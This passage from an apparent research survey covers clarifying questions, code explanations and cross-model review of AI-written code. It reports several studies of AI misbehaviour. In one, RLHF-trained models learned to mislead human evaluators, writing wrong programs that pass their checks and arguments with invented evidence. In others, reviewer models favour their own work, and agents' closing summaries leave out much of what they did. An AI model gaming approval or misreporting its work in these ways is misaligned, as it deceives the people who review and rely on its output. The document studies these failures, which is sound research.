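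Elfeki and colleagues used a similar method. Their 32-billion-parameter model gained 0.3 points for a question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of each task, it received a score for the share of blockers it had found. Its Ask-F1 on new database tasks rose from about 18% to 46%, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 11% to 24%. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about software, and vice versa. There were only 30 test tasks of each kind, and the trained model still completed about 7% of the software tasks.

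### What these tests imply for reviewers

None of these researchers tested a reviewer, so their results apply to code review only indirectly. Suppose a requester who wants A² + B asks for "the square of A + B", and the model writes a program that computes (A + B)². An automated critic that receives the same request will probably approve the program, just as it would overlook the missing rule about frozen goods. If the model had guessed correctly and computed A² + B, the critic might report the right program as wrong. Monperrus's proposal to require several agents to agree would not help, because they would all rely on the same sentence. The critic needs something the writer didn't have, such as a record of what the requester said or a chance to ask.

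A critic can help more when the writer understood the request but still made a mistake. SWE-Clar gives a rough idea of how common this is. GPT-6 Astra's software failed the tests for about 11% of individual requirements, and the model had correctly described roughly two-thirds of those requirements in the separate run. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the share described correctly was about one-third. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna explained that invalid data should cause an error, but its program converted some invalid data into an empty list and carried on. A reviewer with the same understanding as the writer could in principle catch such faults, even when a model reviews its own code. In practice it would catch fewer, because Li and colleagues asked the model about specific requirements, while a reviewer has to work out which requirements to check.

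Finding bugs is also a different skill from asking good questions, which depends on noticing that a request allows several different programs. GPT-6 Astra had the best understanding of clients' requirements in SWE-Clar, but in *Built on Broken Assumptions* it was barely better than random guessing at telling correct submissions from wrong ones. The two studies used very different material, so this doesn't prove that the skills are unrelated, but it is a good reason not to choose a reviewer by its score on a clarification benchmark.

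Finally, a simulated user is an imperfect substitute for a real client. The model playing the user can make mistakes when wording its replies, even when it has the right answers to consult. In SWE-Clar, a second model checked the simulated client's 4,418 replies before the agent saw them and sent back 561, of which about 300 were wrong.

Real clients also differ in how well they can explain what they want. In *Talk2Code*, Yang, Xie and colleagues had a model play users with different levels of programming experience. GPT-4o's programs passed 54% of the tests when it was given a finished conversation with a novice, but 41% when it had to conduct the conversation itself. With experts the drop was smaller, from 57% to 48%. GPT-4o is an old model now, but even the simulated novices were unusually well informed, because the model playing them could see a reference solution.

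When clients in the Upwork conversations changed their minds, Li and colleagues kept only the final requirements, so their simulated client's requirements never change. Of the new requirements that emerged after the original request, about 69% came up in the first quarter of the recorded conversation. The rest came later, in some cases perhaps because the client had seen an early version and realised what was missing. An agent can't learn that kind of requirement by interviewing the client at the start, but a reviewer might learn it later by showing the client the working software.

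## Whether structured explanations improve code and the judgement of its readers

A clarifying question can settle what a program should do before the model writes it. Explaining the code afterwards might help the model notice and fix a mistake, and might help a person who reads the explanation judge the code more accurately. The evidence for these two effects is separate, and an explanation that has neither effect can still leave a reader feeling well informed.

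A structured explanation covers a fixed set of points about code, such as its purpose, assumptions, steps and edge cases. Most experiments have tested simpler forms, such as a comment beside each line.

### How explaining can expose a mistake

Programmers sometimes find a fault by explaining their code line by line to a rubber duck. Putting each line into words makes it easier to notice one that does something unintended. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, had models do the same with their own programs. Their method, Self-Debugging, works like this:

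1. The model writes a program.
2. It explains what each part of the program does. Where possible, the program also runs, and the model sees the result.
3. It compares the explanation with the request. If they differ, it writes a new program and goes through the steps again.

In one example, the request is for the names of customers who have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as an order status. The first database query selects customers with either status. The model's explanation of this query contains the word "or", which reveals the mistake when compared with "both" in the request. The second query selects orders that have both statuses, but no single order can, so it returns an empty table. The third query makes one list of customers for each status and keeps the names that appear in both lists.

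This works because the explanation describes the query as written. If the model had explained that its first query finds customers with both statuses, the explanation would have matched the request and the mistake would have remained.

### How much the explanation adds

The models in this study are long out of date, but the experiments are still useful because they separate the effect of explaining from the effect of seeing test results. Chen and colleagues used three kinds of task: writing database queries, translating programs from C++ to Python, and writing short Python programs. There were no tests for the queries, so the comparison there is with a model that simply declares its query right or wrong. The table gives the share of problems solved:

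| Model | Queries: verdict only | Queries: with explanation | Translation: test results | Translation: with explanation too | Python: test results | Python: with explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 81.3% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 92.5% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.4% | 73.6% | 88.8% | 90.4% | 80.6% | 80.4% |
| StarCoder | 64.9% | 64.9% | 76.4% | 76.6% | 52.2% | 52.2% |

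Chen and colleagues say that explanation consistently improves the queries by 2 to 3%, but only Codex gained that much. The other three models did no better, or barely better, than with a verdict alone. On the other two tasks, using test results to revise the program raised scores by an average of about 7.3 points, and adding an explanation raised them by another 0.6.

Explaining helped Codex most when it had to revise its Python programs without running them. Asking only for a verdict on whether each program was correct lowered its score from 61.4% to 57.6%, because it replaced some working programs with broken ones. Asking for an explanation as well raised the score to 64.4%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did equally well with and without the explanation in that experiment, and tended to be overconfident about their first attempts.

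The explanation step also helped Codex more on the hardest queries, adding about nine points. Many of Codex's mistakes were small omissions. For example, when asked for countries where English and French are official languages, it wrote a query that didn't check whether the languages were official. The explanation didn't mention official status either, so comparing it with the request revealed the omission.

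Current models often reason at length before they answer, so a separate explanation step may add less than it did for Codex. Running the code had a much larger effect, which is more likely to have lasted because a test result gives the model information it can't reliably get by rereading its program.

### Comments that a person can correct

In Self-Debugging, the model compares the explanation with the request. *Enhancing Code Generation via Bidirectional Comment-Level Mutual Grounding* (Di and Zhang, 2025) has a person make this comparison instead. Its tool, PING, adds a comment to each statement in a program. If a comment describes the wrong behaviour, the user rewrites the comment instead of the code, and a model regenerates the program from that point on.

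One of their examples is a function that should add up the binary digits of a number. For 1000, which is 1111101000 in binary, the answer should be 6, but the model's program adds the decimal digits and gets 1. The comment beside the faulty line reads "Convert N to a string". The user edits the comment to say that N should become a binary number without its prefix, and the model writes the code for that, which saves the user from looking up the Python commands.

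After one round of edited comments, Pass@1 on HumanEval rose from 46.3% to 63.4% for Codex and from 74.4% to 79.9% for DeepSeek Coder, the strongest of the four models. These gains are hard to credit to the comments alone, because two experienced programmers made the edits, and they worked only on programs that had already failed the tests, so they could not break a working one. A person who can identify the faulty line and say what it should do has already done most of a reviewer's work. The results mainly show that a model can act on a precise correction.

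Even with this help, PING barely beat the best fully automated method when all the methods used GPT-3.5. PING scored 65.9% to the other method's 65.2% on HumanEval, and 71.1% to 70.4% on a second benchmark, a difference of about one problem on each.

Di and Zhang also had 12 programmers try three tools on tasks such as data analysis and collecting information from web pages. Ten solved their task with PING, eight with GitHub Copilot, and three with a tool that builds a program from step-by-step instructions. The programmers were 10.5% faster with PING than with Copilot. Seven felt confident in the code they wrote with PING and four in the code they wrote with Copilot, so with both tools fewer programmers felt confident than solved the task. The difference of two solved tasks between PING and Copilot could easily be due to chance in a group of 12.

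Most participants wrote no tests while they worked and relied on the comments to understand the code. This was risky, because 16% of a sample of 385 comments contained wrong information. If such errors were independent, a program with ten comments would have an 83% chance of containing at least one error. The comments came from a small, older model, and newer models do much better.

### An accurate account of the wrong function

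Suppose the shop's manager wants to know how many units are on a run of warehouse shelves, including the first and last shelf. A model writes this function:

```python
def units_on_shelves(stock, first, last):
    total = 0
    for shelf in range(first, last):
        total += stock[shelf]
    return total
```

It adds the explanation "Adds up the units on every shelf from first to last, inclusive, and returns the total." But Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the function leaves out the last shelf, an off-by-one error. If shelves 1, 2 and 3 hold 10, 20 and 5 units, the manager should get 35 but gets 30.

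A hurried reviewer compares the explanation with the request and finds that they agree, then glances at the code, sees a loop that mentions `first` and `last`, and approves it. The explanation accurately describes the function the manager asked for, but the model wrote a different one. If the explanation had read "from first up to the shelf before last", the reviewer would have noticed the mistake without reading any code.

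*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) reports a very similar case from an experiment. Participants needed a function to find the most common pair of neighbouring characters in a text, with ties settled alphabetically. One participant chose a suggestion partly because of "reading the comments on what it was doing". The suggestion began with a comment saying that it settled ties alphabetically, but the code didn't, and the participant submitted it without noticing.

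Models are prone to this kind of explanation. In *PyMETA* (2026), models diagnosed students' programs, including some that Python couldn't run because of a syntax error. The models often overlooked the error and discussed the program's logic instead, explaining what the student had meant to write. The same habit would undermine Self-Debugging, because a model that describes its intention will usually find that it matches the request.

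### Measures of a good explanation

The explanation of the shelf function is easy to read and covers everything the function should do, but is false. Researchers therefore measure several qualities separately.

An explanation is correct if its statements are true of the code, and complete if it leaves out no behaviour that matters. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) rates the two separately for 210 explanations from each of two models. One reviewer judged 97.6% of GPT-5.4's explanations fully correct, and the other judged 99.5% fully correct. For a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, the figures were 58% and 66%. A strong current model can evidently describe a single function accurately. But the model in this test was analysing functions from a set of known security weaknesses, and it might be less accurate about code it had just written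 for a purpose of its own.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that led to the model's answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so researchers use indirect tests, whose results can vary by task and model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. The test compares the accuracy of the observer's predictions with and without the explanation.

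An explanation can be faithful to the model's reasoning and still be false. Suppose the model has learned the wrong rule for `range` and explains that the loop covers the last shelf because `range` includes both ends. Python's `range` excludes the end value, but the explanation may give the real reason for the mistake, and a reader could use it to predict the same mistake in the next function. Someone deciding whether to merge a single change mostly needs an explanation that is correct and complete. Faithfulness is more useful to a team that will review many changes from the same model.

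When a verdict on faulty code comes with an explanation, Jin and Chen check whether the explanation identifies the actual fault. They call this fault-awareness, and have GPT-4o compare the explanation with a record of the type of bug and its symptoms. A reviewer that rejected the shelf function because of its variable names would get the verdict right but fail this test, and the code's author would still not know what to fix.

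Readability, or how easily a person can follow the text, is the easiest quality to recognise and the least informative about whether the code works. In *Writing Better Software Explanations*, Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps developers write clearer answers to users' questions about software. In 204 comparisons, 17 people were more satisfied with answers written with the tool than without it. The researchers didn't test whether the clearer answers led to more accurate conclusions. They cite earlier work in which people sometimes preferred a model's wrong answers to programming questions because the answers were well written.

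Training can improve one part of an explanation without improving another. The models in *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) produced short labels and a prose explanation for each program. In one case, the labels correctly stated how the running time grows with input size, while the prose fluently described a different program. Across the reviewed examples, the prose gave the correct running time only about 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing among the three options. The training rewarded labels for agreeing with an automatic check but did not reward the prose for doing so. This supports using fixed fields in explanations, provided that software checks their contents.

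### What readers do with an explanation

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) is the most direct test of whether explanations help programmers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if some condition is false. Each of 86 Python programmers saw ten functions, each with a model-written assertion about its result. They could assume that the function was correct, and had to decide whether the assertion was correct too.

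Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, and they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Experience with programming, Python or language models made no measurable difference.

One of the functions, like the warehouse function, returns the sorted common elements of two lists. The wrong assertion built its expected answer from the first list without removing duplicates. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the right answer is a single 1, but the assertion's expected answer is 1, 1. About 92% of participants who saw a correct assertion for this function recognised that it was correct, while only 10% of those who saw the wrong one noticed the error.

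Some assertions also came with an explanatory comment, which could be exact, leave out a condition, add one, or do both. Kaufman and Murali had predicted that comments would help, but even exact comments made no significant difference to accuracy. With about 140 answers for each kind of comment, the study could have missed a modest benefit but would probably have detected a large one.

Participants were least accurate when comments left out a condition. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had no comment. That difference could be chance, but accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments. Participants who read the incomplete comments were also more confident than those with no comment, at 4.25 compared with 3.99. The incomplete comments apparently made people feel they understood the assertion better without helping them judge it.

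Incomplete explanations are common. Gong and colleagues sorted 432 pull requests whose descriptions at least partly misrepresented the code, and found that 22% of the descriptions understated what the change did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' closing summaries also leave out most of what the agents did.

Follow-up sessions, in which ten developers thought aloud, suggest why the explanations had so little effect. In 31 of 50 cases, the developers read the documentation or comment first and then checked the code against it. This is efficient when the text is right, but it also means they look for what the text told them to expect. In the main experiment, participants who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one.

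Reviewers seem to notice when a description is badly wrong. Among the pull requests that Gong and colleagues studied, projects merged 28% of those whose descriptions clearly didn't match the code, and 80% of the rest. But more than half of the mismatched pull requests came from GitHub Copilot, and projects merged only 3.4% of those. Many of them may have been unfinished or empty, which is easy to see and a good reason not to merge. The gap was smaller for OpenAI's Codex agent, which wrote most of the pull requests in the study. Projects merged 62.5% of its mismatched pull requests and 87.2% of its others.

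Explanations can also raise people's trust in an automated reviewer. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 34 people in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* and found that trust was highest when the reviewer gave the fullest explanation. Trust is only useful if people trust the reviewer more when it is right than when it is wrong, and the trust ratings can't show whether they did.

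### Whether a clearer structure helps

Some people who use model-written programs can't read code, so they can judge only the explanation. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested marketing and sales staff in this position. A model analysed sales data for a fictional television company, and the participants read an account of its methods and results. The researchers had checked that each account was comprehensive and matched the code. They also warned participants that the model often made mistakes, and offered a bonus for finding the most.

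The participants still missed many serious flaws, including some that took no technical knowledge to spot. They were better at noticing errors in the account than omissions from it. For instance, most didn't object when an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays. An accurate explanation therefore isn't enough if the reader doesn't know what it should include.

Virk and Liu then split the accounts into separate steps. In one task, the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of ten people had noticed this in the original paragraphs, compared with eight of nine who read the list of steps. When the researchers added two alternative methods to each step, only four of nine noticed. Yet for four other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, though usually not flaws that the alternatives pointed to. With nine people in each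 group, these differences are only suggestive. A list of steps may make an obvious flaw easier to see, and technical alternatives may distract from it.

A much larger study, *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (Bernstein, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tested whether explanations with different focuses improve understanding. It gave 971 first-year students three explanations of each program. Some students got one explanation each of what the code does, the concept behind it and its goal, while others got three general explanations. Students with the varied set scored about eight points higher on open questions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two groups found their explanations about equally helpful.

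If the eight-point gain is real, the students benefited without noticing, whereas people in Kaufman and Murali's experiment felt more confident but did not benefit. Asking readers whether an explanation helped them is therefore a poor substitute for testing them. The programs the students read were correct, so the study measured how well they understood working code, not whether they could find a fault.

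### When training rewards approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people like, or that software predicts they will like. This could teach a model to produce work that looks right whether or not it is. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models that are now well out of date.

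For programming, Wen and colleagues trained the model with a stand-in for human approval. They had noticed that their evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs. The model's training raised the students' approval rate by 14.3 percentage points, though its programs were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong programs the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

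The programs came without explanations, so persuasive writing can't account for this. The trained model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so the students tended to test it instead of reading it. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas the original model's usually failed the first. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't making less effort.

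The other half of the study tested persuasive explanations by having a model answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers. Wen and colleagues trained one version with a reward based on careful human judgements of such arguments and another with a reward based on general chat preferences. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. The trained models had become better at inventing or selecting evidence and at keeping a wrong argument consistent.

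When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models misled people far less often. So the problem was the gap between what the reward measured and what people wanted. A company that trained a model on how much reviewers liked its explanations would risk creating a similar gap, since reviewers might well like the explanation of the shelf function.

### Explanations that a reader can check

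A reader can check an explanation without trusting it if it contains something to run. For the shelf function, a model could add the example "With 10, 20 and 5 units on shelves 1 to 3, the total for shelves 1 to 3 is 35." Running the function gives 30. A person still has to decide whether the code or the example is wrong, but software can find the mismatch before anyone starts reading.

A list of edge cases can work the same way. If the list includes the claim that the function returns the contents of a single shelf when `first` and `last` are the same, running the function once with equal values would disprove this, because it returns 0.

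The choice of example matters because the faulty function would give the right answer if shelf 3 were empty. The example is also much weaker if the model gets the expected result by running its own code. The example would then give the total as 30, and the reader would catch the mistake only by adding up the shelves.

The live programming experiment is the closest test of this approach. Its 17 participants chose among model-written suggestions, and eight of them had an editor that showed the value of each variable as the program ran. None of the eight misjudged a suggestion or ran out of time, while the other nine did so in six of their 18 attempts. The difference wasn't statistically significant on either task, but how people found the fault supports the idea. Five of the eight noticed the problem with ties because the editor showed several pairs of characters with the same count. In the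 other group, two of the three people who missed it had run the code but looked only at the final answer.

Assertions are another form of explanation that can be checked, although Kaufman and Murali's participants judged them badly by reading. Nine out of ten people accepted the wrong assertion about the two lists, but running it with a duplicate in the first list would raise an error. The developers who thought aloud often made a similar check once they became suspicious, working through an input on which the assertion would fail in 18 of the 29 cases where they decided it was wrong.

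*Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) proposes questioning the model after it fixes a bug. The model receives an altered version of the faulty function and has to explain how to repair that version, then say whether the explanation also applies to the original. For the shelf function, the altered version might count backwards. A model that had understood why the last shelf was missing should give an explanation that fits both versions, while one that had only found a change that worked might not. A model that misunderstands `range` in the same way each time could still pass.

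Stated assumptions can expose a misunderstood request, but they wouldn't reveal the off-by-one error, because the assumption that the last shelf counts is right and the code fails to follow it. None of these experiments tested stated assumptions on their own. The closest test was of Virk and Liu's list of alternatives, which also showed readers that the model had made a choice, and its results were mixed.

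## Whether review by a second model corrects the first

The main argument for cross-model review is that a second model may catch errors that the first would miss again when reviewing its own code. Companies train their models on somewhat different data and in different ways, so a second model might handle Python's `range` correctly even if the one that wrote the faulty shelf function did not.

The second model could make the same mistake as the first, or be too weak to follow a difficult program. It could also rewrite a program that already worked, because it was asked to look for faults.

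Needless rewriting does more harm when the writer is good. Let w be the share of drafts that fail, f the chance that review repairs a failing draft, and g the chance that review breaks a working one. Review then changes Pass@1 by

w × f − (1 − w) × g,

which is positive only if f/g is greater than (1 − w)/w. If half of the drafts fail, a reviewer only has to repair failing drafts at a higher rate than it breaks working ones. If one draft in ten fails, its repair rate has to be more than nine times as high. As models become better writers, their reviewers have to become much more careful.

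### Claude and GPT-5.5 review each other's programs

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested every combination of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer. Each model wrote Python programs for the same 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench. The problems were released after the models' training data ended, so neither model could have memorised the answers.

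The reviewer received the problem and the draft, but had no memory of writing it, even in self-review. It had to look for bugs, missed edge cases and inefficiencies, and return a final program, which could be the original if nothing was wrong. It could not run the code. Hidden tests then judged the result:

| Writer | Reviewer | Pass@1 | Fixes | Regressions | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
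|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118 s |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 | 39 s |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 68 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112 s |

Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failing drafts (79%) and broke five of the 83 working ones (6%). GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's ten failing drafts (30%) and broke 13 of the 106 working ones (12%).

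The drafts explain part of this contrast. GPT-5.5's repair rate was about 2.4 times its rate of breaking programs, but on Claude's drafts the ratio had to exceed 10.6 for review to help. On GPT-5.5's own drafts, where far more programs needed repair, the same two rates would have left Pass@1 almost unchanged. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate the effect of the models' order from the difference in how well they write code.

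McNemar's test was used to compare the arrangements, counting only problems that one arrangement solved and the other didn't. GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts fixed three failed solutions and broke 13 correct ones. If review made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Correcting for the number of comparisons raises that figure to 4.6%. If the review had broken two fewer solutions, even the uncorrected figure would have exceeded 5%. The evidence that review improved GPT-5.5's drafts is stronger, with corrected figures of 0.1% for Claude's review and 2.2% for self-review.

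Thirteen problems passed only when Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's code, and five passed only when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's, but the difference was not significant (corrected p = 0.14). The researchers' advice to have Claude review GPT-5.5, and not the reverse, therefore depends on comparing each arrangement with the writing model's own unreviewed drafts.

### Repairs and rewrites

At least one of Claude's 26 fixes had little to do with programming. GPT-5.5 had put a program inside the formatting marks that set off code in a chat window, and the grader couldn't read it. Claude removed the marks, as a simple script could have done, and the program passed. Xiang and colleagues describe a handful of cases and don't count how many fixes were of this kind. If several were, GPT-5.5's drafts were better than 71.6% suggests, and both kinds of review added less than the table shows.

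Other fixes were real corrections. In one self-review, GPT-5.5 restored some values that its draft had wrongly deleted and left the rest of the program alone. The reported examples of harmful reviews were more drastic or less careful. Claude had used a sorted list to solve a moving-median problem, and GPT-5.5 replaced the list with a different data structure that failed the tests. In another program, GPT-5.5 deleted one of its own checks, which had protected an edge case.

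From such cases, Xiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 tends to start over when unsure, while Claude makes smaller repairs. They did not measure how often either model rewrote a draft. The instructions may also have encouraged rewriting, because every review had to end with a complete program and had no separate step for deciding whether to change anything.

Jin and Chen found in their experiments that models rejected correct programs more often when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict. To limit these mistaken rejections, they propose testing both the original program and the reviewer's version before accepting the change. In the warehouse example, running both versions on lists containing 6, 8 and 1 would expose a reviewer's needless conversion to a set.

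This would prevent only regressions that the tests can detect, but current coding agents can run code and write more tests. Xiang and colleagues say their results probably understate what such an agent could achieve as a reviewer.

### A different model or a stronger one

Replacing self-review with review by the other model helped GPT-5.5's drafts but hurt Claude's. For GPT-5.5's drafts, using Claude as the reviewer instead of GPT-5.5 raised Pass@1 by 5.2 points. For Claude's drafts, using GPT-5.5 instead of Claude lowered it by 8.6 points. On average, Pass@1 was 6.9 points higher with Claude's reviews than with GPT-5.5's, and 1.7 points lower with cross-model review than with self-review. These averages are rough because there were only 116 problems, but they suggest that the reviewer's strength matters more than whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the draft.

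Both models also broke working programs more often when the other had written them. Claude broke 6% of GPT-5.5's working drafts and 3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 broke 12% of Claude's and 7% of its own. A reviewer may be quicker to replace an approach it wouldn't have chosen. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Claude's working drafts include answers to problems GPT-5.5 couldn't solve.

As the reviewer, Claude returns a whole program, so it could have ignored GPT-5.5's draft and solved the problem from scratch. It would probably have passed about 91.4% of the problems that way, slightly more than it did as a reviewer. Claude working alone also cost about half as much as GPT-5.5 with a Claude review. On these figures, a team with access to both models should have had Claude write the program and skipped the review.

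The same reasoning doesn't account for GPT-5.5's gain from self-review. A new attempt that ignored the draft would have passed about 71.6% of the time, while self-reviewed code passed 84.5% of the time, so having a draft to check probably helped. But GPT-5.5 might have gained as much from a longer first attempt. It spent less than half as long on a draft as Claude did, and Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude does more of its checking before it answers. They didn't test GPT-5.5 alone with a larger budget, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from a second look and how much from extra computation.

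### Errors planted in code and documents

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured which errors reviewers found but did not ask them to repair any. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all, which were factual mistakes, contradictions, missing context, missing functions or failures to recover from problems. The October 2026 study used ten arrangements of reviewers and 900 review sessions.

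In the main comparison, reviewers saw the finished piece but not the request that produced it. Claude, in a fresh session, found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Of these, 35 were the same, so together the two models found 85, or 56.7% of the errors. Two fresh sessions of Claude together found 64, or 42.7%. The 14-point difference is statistically significant.

GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as two Claude reviews together, so the mixed pair may have done better because it included a stronger reviewer. Song checked this by comparing the pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces with complete results, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Song concludes that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a different model from that of a more capable one.

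The two models also shared more findings than they would have if each had found its errors independently. They shared 35 errors and found 85 between them, whereas independent reviewers would have shared about 24 (56 × 64 / 150) and found about 96. Some errors were probably easier to find than others. Neither model found 65 of the 150 errors, and adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the combined share found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

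Only a third of this material was code, and the outside reviewer had no clear advantage on it. On the Python modules, a fresh Claude session had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request and 29.8% without it. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 did better, with about 41 or 42% compared with 24.5% for Claude. Song doesn't report how many errors the pairs of reviewers found in code alone, so the 14-point gain from a mixed pair may not hold for software bugs.

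The scoring is another reason for caution, because it may have exaggerated the benefit of adding GPT-5.4. Software matched the reviewers' reports to the planted errors by line number and by keywords, which were mostly Korean. In the run behind the main comparison, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, so the software may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. The records of Claude's reviews also contain no raw output to check them against.

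The result held across repeated runs. Mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. However, the same reviews appear in several pairs.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside reviewer, had a lower overall F1 than a fresh Claude session (24.0% against 28.6%). By a rough keyword count, about 9% of outside reviewers' false reports came from gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. Most of these reports wrongly claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist, perhaps because it was missing from the reviewer's training data. A model is less likely to make this mistake about code it wrote itself.

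### Mistakes that models share

How well Monperrus's proposal to require several agents to agree before a merge would work depends on how often the agents make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two of the 71 models in one data set both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models from different companies also tended to share errors. When one model judged another, it marked their shared mistakes as correct, and so overrated models weaker than itself.

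Programs show a similar pattern. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests for unrelated reasons, they should fail 6 × 6 / 30 = 1.2 of the same tests on average. About 66% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than this kind of calculation predicts, and the share was 72% on edge cases.

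The researchers then combined programs by majority vote, so that a group of three passes a test if at least two of its programs do. Voting achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, but only 27% when a single model had written all three. Changing the prompt hardly affected how often programs failed together, so asking one model to be creative is a poor substitute for using another model.

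Unlike Kim and colleagues, Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models had the most distinctive failures. They tested fewer models, most of them now old, on a very different task, so it isn't clear whether the mistakes of today's best models are becoming more similar or less similar.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested for shared failures in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* by repeating a 1986 experiment in which human programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. Coding agents wrote 48 versions in three programming languages, using models from several companies, and the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were unrelated.

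Many of the agents had made the same mistake in geometry. The program needed the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are nearly in a line, the smallest circle around the two outermost points also contains the third, while the circle through all three is enormous. A reviewer with the same misconception would approve the code. The human programmers in the original experiment had also shared mistakes in geometry, so using human reviewers would not remove this problem.

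Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single versions to 131 for groups of three. But more than half of the single-version average comes from one very bad program that failed 10,469 times, and without it the average would be about 173. Majority voting works well against one unusually bad program but much less well against a mistake that most of the group has made. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs.

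These studies tested writers, not reviewers, and a reviewer may recognise a mistake in someone else's program that it would have made itself. Even so, the results suggest that requiring several agents to agree would probably work less well than if their mistakes were unrelated.

### Self-preference and fresh sessions

A model that reviews its own work may also favour it. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), models from 2024 were given problems with known solutions, some of them in programming, and chose between their own answers and those of other models. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, mainly because those answers were better. Models that wrote correct programs more often were also better at telling correct programs from wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.90.

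The preference did harm when a model's own program was wrong and the other was right. In those cases, large models still chose their own program roughly 50 to 75% of the time. Models made this mistake less often when they were allowed to reason at length before giving a verdict.

A model can also be too lenient when it reviews code in the conversation where it wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate the same patch either in that conversation or in a new one. Ratings in the original conversation were higher, especially for patches that failed their tests. A passing patch would get a higher rating than a failing one about 99% of the time in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. In one test with insecure code, models were five times as likely to approve a patch in the conversation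 that had produced it.

Telling a model that it had written the patch did not have this effect. A team can therefore avoid the bias by opening a new session with the same model, without using a second model. Comparing self-review in the original session with cross-model review in a new one would confound the effect of changing models with the effect of starting a new session. Xiang and colleagues avoided this by starting every review in a new session.

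Song found a smaller benefit from using a fresh session. Claude's F1 was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original conversation, which also contained the request. The difference wasn't significant. Asking for another review in the same conversation was clearly worse, at 21.7%. The prompt for that review said Claude might have missed something, which may have led it to report faults that weren't there.

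### Several rounds of feedback

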